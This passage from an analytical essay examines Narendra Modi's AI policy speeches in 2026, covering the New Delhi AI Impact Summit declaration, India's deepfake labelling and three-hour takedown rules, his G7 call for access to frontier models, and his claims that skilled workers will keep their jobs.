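Like his Paris remark about human responsibility, his conclusion leaves the problem of control unsolved. Humans do choose the goal in the thought experiment, but they specify it badly and cannot correct it afterwards. Solving the control problem would require ways to give machines better goals, test what they have learned and keep them correctable.

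Modi finished by describing India's AI resources, saying that the IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 GPUs and would add 24,000 more in the next six months, and that a national platform offered more than 7,500 datasets and 270 AI models. The government explainer from four days earlier lists over 9,500 datasets, so his speechwriters may have used an old figure. It also gives a target of 100,000 GPUs.

### What the summit produced

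The summit's main product was the New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). China endorsed it, and so did Britain and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year before.

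The declaration committed its signatories to very little. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a platform for sharing successful uses and a network of scientific institutions. On safety, they recognise the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and best practices. The declaration does not mention deepfakes, watermarks, children or human oversight. According to Transformer, the working group on safety had also planned a "global governance framework for AI", but the declaration contains nothing by that name.

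Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature may show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. If so, Modi gained American support by dropping the kind of compact he had asked for in Johannesburg.

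A group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI made two further promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They would publish, by the next summit, anonymised figures on how people use AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, and would improve testing of their models in more languages and cultures. The usage figures should help governments see which jobs AI is changing. Better testing in Indian languages could make models safer as well as more useful in India, if companies check for harmful answers as well as wrong ones. But neither promise obliges a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or to hold back one that fails.

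The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were "a good sign", and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome.

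The organisers had more success with investors. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years, and he put the commitments at over $250 billion, according to Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India*. The Reliance and Adani pledges total $210 billion but run well beyond two years, so the overall figure does not show how much will be invested in that period. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced large Indian investments before the summit, as Fortune's *India cobbles together 200 billion plus for data center investment* (2026) notes. Companies can also cut or delay their pledges.

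### What India had enacted

India had published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The drafting committee set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", which meant that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. The committee also listed loss of control among the risks and recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors, a national database of AI incidents and proper funding for India's AI Safety Institute. These were recommendations, and Krishnan said in December that the government did not want to "rush headlong" into tight regulation.

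In a statement that month, the Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies under law, and that India did not need a general AI law at this stage. Weeks earlier, Modi had asked other G20 countries to agree that important AI systems must be auditable, which his own government had chosen not to require.

On deepfakes it went much further. On 10 February 2026 the IT ministry issued binding rules on "synthetically generated information", meaning AI-made or altered audio and video realistic enough to pass for real people or events. They took effect on 20 February, the day after Modi's address. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes them as India's first binding obligations specific to AI. The main duties, as explained in Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal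 content* (2026), are these:

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Platforms that offer tools for making synthetic content | Block illegal uses, such as false documents and sexual images made without consent; label the rest prominently and embed permanent markers of its origin |
| Social media platforms with more than 5 million Indian users | Ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label it |
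| All platforms | Obey government and court orders to remove content within three hours, down from 36 |

The deadline for intimate images that someone has posted without consent is two hours. Routine editing, such as colour correction, is exempt.

The rules put into law much of what Modi had been asking for since 2023, and there is a good case for removing fakes quickly. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* (2026) points out that a fake video can spread in minutes while a complaint moves "at the pace of paperwork". Removal after 36 hours may come too late to help much when someone has put a woman's face into a pornographic video.

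But the three-hour deadline covers anything that officials or courts order a platform to remove, including genuine posts made without AI. Lawyers will usually advise a platform to delete even a lawful post, because missing the deadline puts its legal immunity at risk, while deleting the post risks only annoying a user. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute expects more takedowns for this reason, as Murali Krishnan (2026) reports in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected that the ministry had added sweeping prohibitions that were not in the consultation draft, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

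In October 2025, before it shortened the deadline, the government formalised Sahyog, a home ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices. A state official can therefore demand the removal of an embarrassing video, and the platform has three hours to question the demand. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticises the portal for its lack of transparency and safeguards. Indian courts allow limits on free speech only if they are necessary and come with adequate safeguards, and the rules look weakest on safeguards.

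The labels may also fail technically. The digital rights group SFLC.in argues in its *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) that people can remove watermarks and bypass embedded markers. The ministry's later draft would require a visible label throughout a video, which would make careless sharing less likely.

### The argument over "impact"

People who worry about frontier AI could point to a steady decline in the summits' focus on safety. Governments at Bletchley acknowledged that humans might lose control of AI, companies at Seoul promised safety testing, and companies at New Delhi promised usage statistics. Over the same period, the models became much more capable. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that brings governments together on AI safety, told Transformer that the summit's seven themes were too many and that a good consultant would advise pushing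 "one thing, maybe two".

Rights groups, many of which had also disliked the earlier summits, had a different complaint. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* argues that voluntary promises create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before, and that talk of AI for development hides who pays for it and who profits. Its best evidence concerns the digital public infrastructure that Modi offers as a model. Automated systems have shut Indians out of welfare benefits with little accountability, and Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate the country's open payment system. Amnesty International made a related point about predictive policing and biometric surveillance, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism for failing to deliver binding* (2026). On this view, the organisers considered only AI's benefits.

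The organisers could claim to have admitted far more people than any previous host. India recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). Alanoca and Okolo add that civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day the technology chiefs attended, and that the only all-women panel got the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

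Defenders of the summit reply that poorer countries have different priorities. A government short of doctors and teachers may reasonably care more about getting AI than about whether a model misbehaves in a Californian laboratory. PIB makes the official case that access to computing power, data and models increasingly determines who can "innovate, compete and govern". Some safety advocates accept part of this. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer it was "a flaw" that the field had not done a good job of bringing the Global South into the conversation.

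This is a good reason to put access on the agenda, but a weaker reason to remove safety from the results. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would spread beyond the country that built the model, and poorer countries would find it harder to recover. The reply also doesn't address the rights groups' objections, since the people who lose their benefits to a faulty system are mostly the poor people in whose name the government promotes AI.

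Analysts attribute the shift mainly to who attended. Brookings points to a widespread fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School doubted that a leading AI power would discuss the national security aspects of AI with countries far behind it. She has proposed that a small group of leading countries and companies handle the safety of advanced AI while a broader forum discusses its uses. India develops no frontier models, so it might well be left out of the small group.

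## Modi's speeches after the summit and his argument about jobs

Four months after the New Delhi summit, Modi again asked other governments for common rules on AI. On 17 June 2026 he was a guest at the summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, in Evian, France. He spoke in a session on "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of AI". According to the official text on PMINDIA, he said the real measure of AI is how much it "empowers ordinary people". He compared his MANAV principles with a recent message from the Pope, who had asked for meaningful human control of the technology.

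Modi spoke about children at greater length than he had in New Delhi. He said AI could teach them in their own languages, but without safeguards it could expose them to misinformation, deepfakes and exploitation. He thought the outcome would depend more on "values, design choices, and governance frameworks" than on the technology. If he is right, governments have good reason to make rules, because they can influence all three.

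### Four suggestions in Evian

Modi then offered the G7 four suggestions:

- Developers should make AI systems safe by design, so that safety is never "an afterthought".
- Governments should develop common standards, testing frameworks and regulatory sandboxes for deploying AI.
- They should cooperate against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud, and encourage watermarks and content authentication tools.
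- They should make sure that the benefits of AI reach every country of the Global South.

Safety by design is harder for a language model than for a bridge. Engineers can calculate much of a bridge's strength from the drawings, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and its developers discover it mostly by testing. Safety by design therefore depends heavily on the testing that Modi asked for next.

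A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of real users under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. For example, a regulator could watch how an AI tool that reads X-rays performs in a few clinics before deciding what to require everywhere. Sandboxes work when any harm stays inside the trial, so they are less useful for a model that can help with a cyberattack, because a single user could do damage far outside it. The official summary of the speech, carried in ThePrint's *‘AI must empower people, protect human dignity’* (2026), uses "regulatory guidelines" where the full text refers to sandboxes, so his officials may not have attached much weight to the term.

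Modi cited civil aviation and shipping as models for common standards. He had already compared digital rules to aviation in 2024, but had asked only for "Do's and Don'ts". In Evian he connected the comparison to testing, which brought him closer to his 2023 request for testing protocols, though he again did not say who would run the tests.

Shipping may be the more useful model for India. A port authority can inspect a foreign ship and detain it if it breaks international rules, so a country that builds few ships still has some power over the ones that visit. India could similarly refuse to let companies offer untested models to its users, and its market is large enough that companies would care. But Modi's IT ministry tried something like this in March 2024, when it told platforms to get permission for "under-testing" models, and dropped the requirement after two weeks. Checking a frontier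 model is also harder than checking a ship's hull, because researchers have no agreed test that shows a model is safe.

Content authentication was a useful addition to the watermarks Modi had often recommended against deepfakes. A watermark marks the fake, so a forger gains by removing it. Authentication tools attach a signed record of origin and edits to genuine material, and removing that record only makes the file look less trustworthy. But viewers can't treat a missing record as suspicious until most cameras and apps add one.

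### Access to frontier models

Modi's most pointed request in Evian, separate from the four suggestions, was that democratic nations should have access to frontier AI models to protect their critical infrastructure (systems such as power grids and banks). He said these models were creating "unprecedented opportunities" in cyber security, and that no country could be secure in cyberspace unless all were.

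Two months earlier, in April, the American company Anthropic had held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

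Restrictions like these can leave defenders outside the selected group at a disadvantage. An organisation with early access can find and fix weaknesses in its own network before attackers get a similar tool, while a bank or grid operator without access has to wait. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work, since someone testing a network's defences asks many of the same questions as someone attacking it.

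Modi named no model, company or country. In a report for The New Indian Express, *Technology can lead to progress only when it is democratized*, Jacob (2026) connected his remarks on access the next day to recent American restrictions on foreigners' use of some advanced models. This was the newspaper's interpretation, not an official's, but the timing makes it plausible. Modi also met President Trump in Evian. According to the official account published by ThePrint, they reviewed progress in defence, strategic technologies, energy and trade. The account does not mention access to AI models.

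Modi's argument has merit because countries run much of the same software, so repairing a flaw in one place can protect people everywhere. But if no country is secure until all are, the argument supports access for every country, and Modi asked for it only for democracies. That limit would suit India, which counts itself as a democracy and would not want China to have the same tools. It would also exclude some of the Global South countries that, later in the same speech, he said should share in the benefits of AI.

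Wide access also carries serious risks. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses can help attackers find them too, and each additional organisation that holds it is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. Governments employ hackers, who could use the model for attacks. Companies could instead give supervised access to the operators of grids, hospitals and banks in many countries, which would meet most of Modi's stated purpose at less risk. He did not say whether he wanted access for such operators or for governments.

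### VivaTech and the BRICS summit

On 18 June Modi spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris where India was the "AI Country Partner". "For India, AI means 'All Inclusive'," he said, according to PMINDIA's *PM’s address during VivaTech 2026 in Paris* (2026). He argued that technology leads to progress only when it is "democratized", citing an AI application that advises millions of women dairy farmers in their own language. He told investors that India was simplifying its regulations and offering more than $50 billion in incentives. Although he had asked the G7 for common standards no more than a day earlier, he did not mention testing or the dangers of AI, such as deepfakes. The omission is not surprising in a pitch to investors, but it shows how much his emphasis depends on the audience.

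India also hosted the 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. Speaking in Hindi, Modi warned that "the weaponisation of technology and critical minerals can hinder our shared progress", according to Hindustan Times' *PM Modi flags ‘weaponisation’ of technology, minerals at Brics outreach session* (2026). He said the group had therefore emphasised inclusivity in adopting technology. He may have been referring to export controls, such as US restrictions on sales of advanced chips and Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

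The BRICS leaders as a group went further on AI and pushed for coordinated global rules, as Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’* (2026) reports. In their joint declaration, which El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026) reproduces, they also called for developing countries to have a larger role in global decisions generally. This was close to Modi's own position, but the declaration belongs to all the members, including governments he would have excluded from the access he requested in Evian.

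### How Modi argues that skilled workers are safe

In his VivaTech speech Modi did not discuss people whose work AI might replace. He had addressed the worry about job losses in February 2025 in Paris, saying that technology had not made work disappear in the past but had changed its nature and created new kinds. In New Delhi a year later he cited the internet, which brought jobs nobody had foreseen, and asked for reskilling to become a mass movement. On 21 November 2026 he told trade school students in Lucknow that "no one can take away the livelihood of a skilled person", as IANS's *‘Skills, not AI, will secure livelihoods’* (2026) quotes him.

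Across these remarks, Modi argues that AI will change or end some jobs and create others that nobody can yet name. People will get the new jobs by learning new skills, he argues, so anyone with skills will be able to earn a living. The last step is the weakest, because a person can be highly skilled at something that employers no longer need.

Modi was speaking at a graduation ceremony for industrial training institutes (ITIs), which teach trades. Earlier that day he had visited an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), one of the country's elite engineering schools, and he said students at both were equally important, according to IANS's *Skills hold key; IITs, ITIs youth vital for India’s future* (2026). The Hitavada's *AI can’t take jobs of skilled workers, assures PM Modi* (2026) reports his complaint that British rulers had designed Indian education to produce clerks. He has a point.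 AI can now do much of a clerk's work but can't rewire a house or repair a pump, so a trade may well be safer than a desk job for some years.

But engineers are skilled too, and AI agents now do much of the programming that young engineers used to do. Accountants are in a similar position. In June, Modi had told a conference of India's chartered accountants in a message that AI tools "allied with human judgement" would help professionals deliver greater value, according to The Pioneer's *AI to speed up India’s journey to developed nation* (2026). That may be true of accountants who keep their jobs, but if one can do the work of three, a firm may need fewer.

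Modi had been more careful in an October 2023 message, when he said it was "no longer enough to learn a skill and expect it to sustain you" for life. In that message, published on narendramodi.in, he recommended a cycle of "skilling, upskilling, and reskilling", as he had in 2020. Banerjee (2026) reports in *PM Modi Says AI Cannot Take Away Jobs From Skilled Workers* that even in Lucknow he urged the ITIs to modernise their courses. So he probably meant that people who keep learning will be safe. That claim is more plausible, but it depends on good courses and on employers who want the skills they teach.

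His government has put money into training. In October 2025 Modi launched programmes for young people worth more than 62,000 crore rupees (PMINDIA's *PM addresses Kaushal Deekshant Samaroh*), about six times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. On 15 August 2026 he promised to train 10 million young people in AI skills within a year (narendramodi.in's *PM announces AI skilling of 1 crore youth in one year*, 2026). By comparison, the government's main skills scheme, which began in 2015, had trained nearly 15 million people by October 2023. To train two-thirds as many in one year, the government will probably need short online courses, which could teach people to use a chatbot well but are unlikely to prepare many of them for a new occupation.

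In a July 2026 paper from PIB, the government acknowledges that AI and automation are "reshaping the nature of work" and cites a survey in which employability rose from 46% in 2020 to 56.4% in 2026. This is progress, but more than two-fifths still lack the skills employers want, even before any further change from AI.

Modi's account of Indian history in Lucknow is also awkward for his claim. He said invaders had tried to destroy Indian craftsmanship by cutting off artisans' thumbs. Economic historians attribute its decline more to the cheap machine-made yarn and cloth that British mills sent to India in the 19th century, which put many skilled spinners and weavers out of work. Skill protected artisans only where machines copied their work badly and customers would still pay for handwork, as with the Banarasi silk that Modi praised in the same speech.

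### Call centres and IT services

Call centres are a useful test, because chatbots can do customer service and poorer countries sell it to richer ones. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though that does not prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

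In the Philippines, by contrast, the industry's association says that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association has an interest in reporting good news, but both findings could be correct. The Philippine figure includes back-office work as well as calls, and companies cutting costs in rich countries may be moving some of their remaining work to Manila. If so, the Philippines could gain jobs while the world as a whole loses them, at least until chatbots become cheaper than Filipino workers.

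India's technology and outsourcing companies employ more than five million people. In July 2025 the largest, Tata Consultancy Services, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, mostly among middle and senior staff. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and said AI was not the reason. The cuts are therefore weak evidence that AI is destroying Indian jobs, but they count against the Lucknow claim taken literally, because most of the people losing their jobs were experienced professionals.

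The Revelio figures suggest that many workers could end up poorer even if most of Modi's argument is right, and work continues and people find new jobs. He has spoken much less about how good people's livelihoods will be than about whether they will have one.

### What earlier technologies can show

History supports part of Modi's case. People have often predicted that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment, and so far they have been wrong. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, and employers hire people for the tasks that machines can't do. The internet example suits India, because cheap international connections made its call centres and much of its IT industry possible. It also shows that people's inability to name AI's future jobs doesn't prove there will be none.

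But these precedents do not show whether the people who lose their jobs will get the new ones, how long that will take or what the new jobs will pay. They are also a poor guide if AI becomes able to do most new tasks as soon as those tasks appear. Earlier machines left a wide range of work that people did better, and employment depended on that work to recover.

India faces another difficulty because it exports services. If an American bank replaces an Indian call centre with a chatbot, the bank and its customers keep the savings and will spend most of them in the United States. New jobs may follow, as Modi expects, but many could be outside India.
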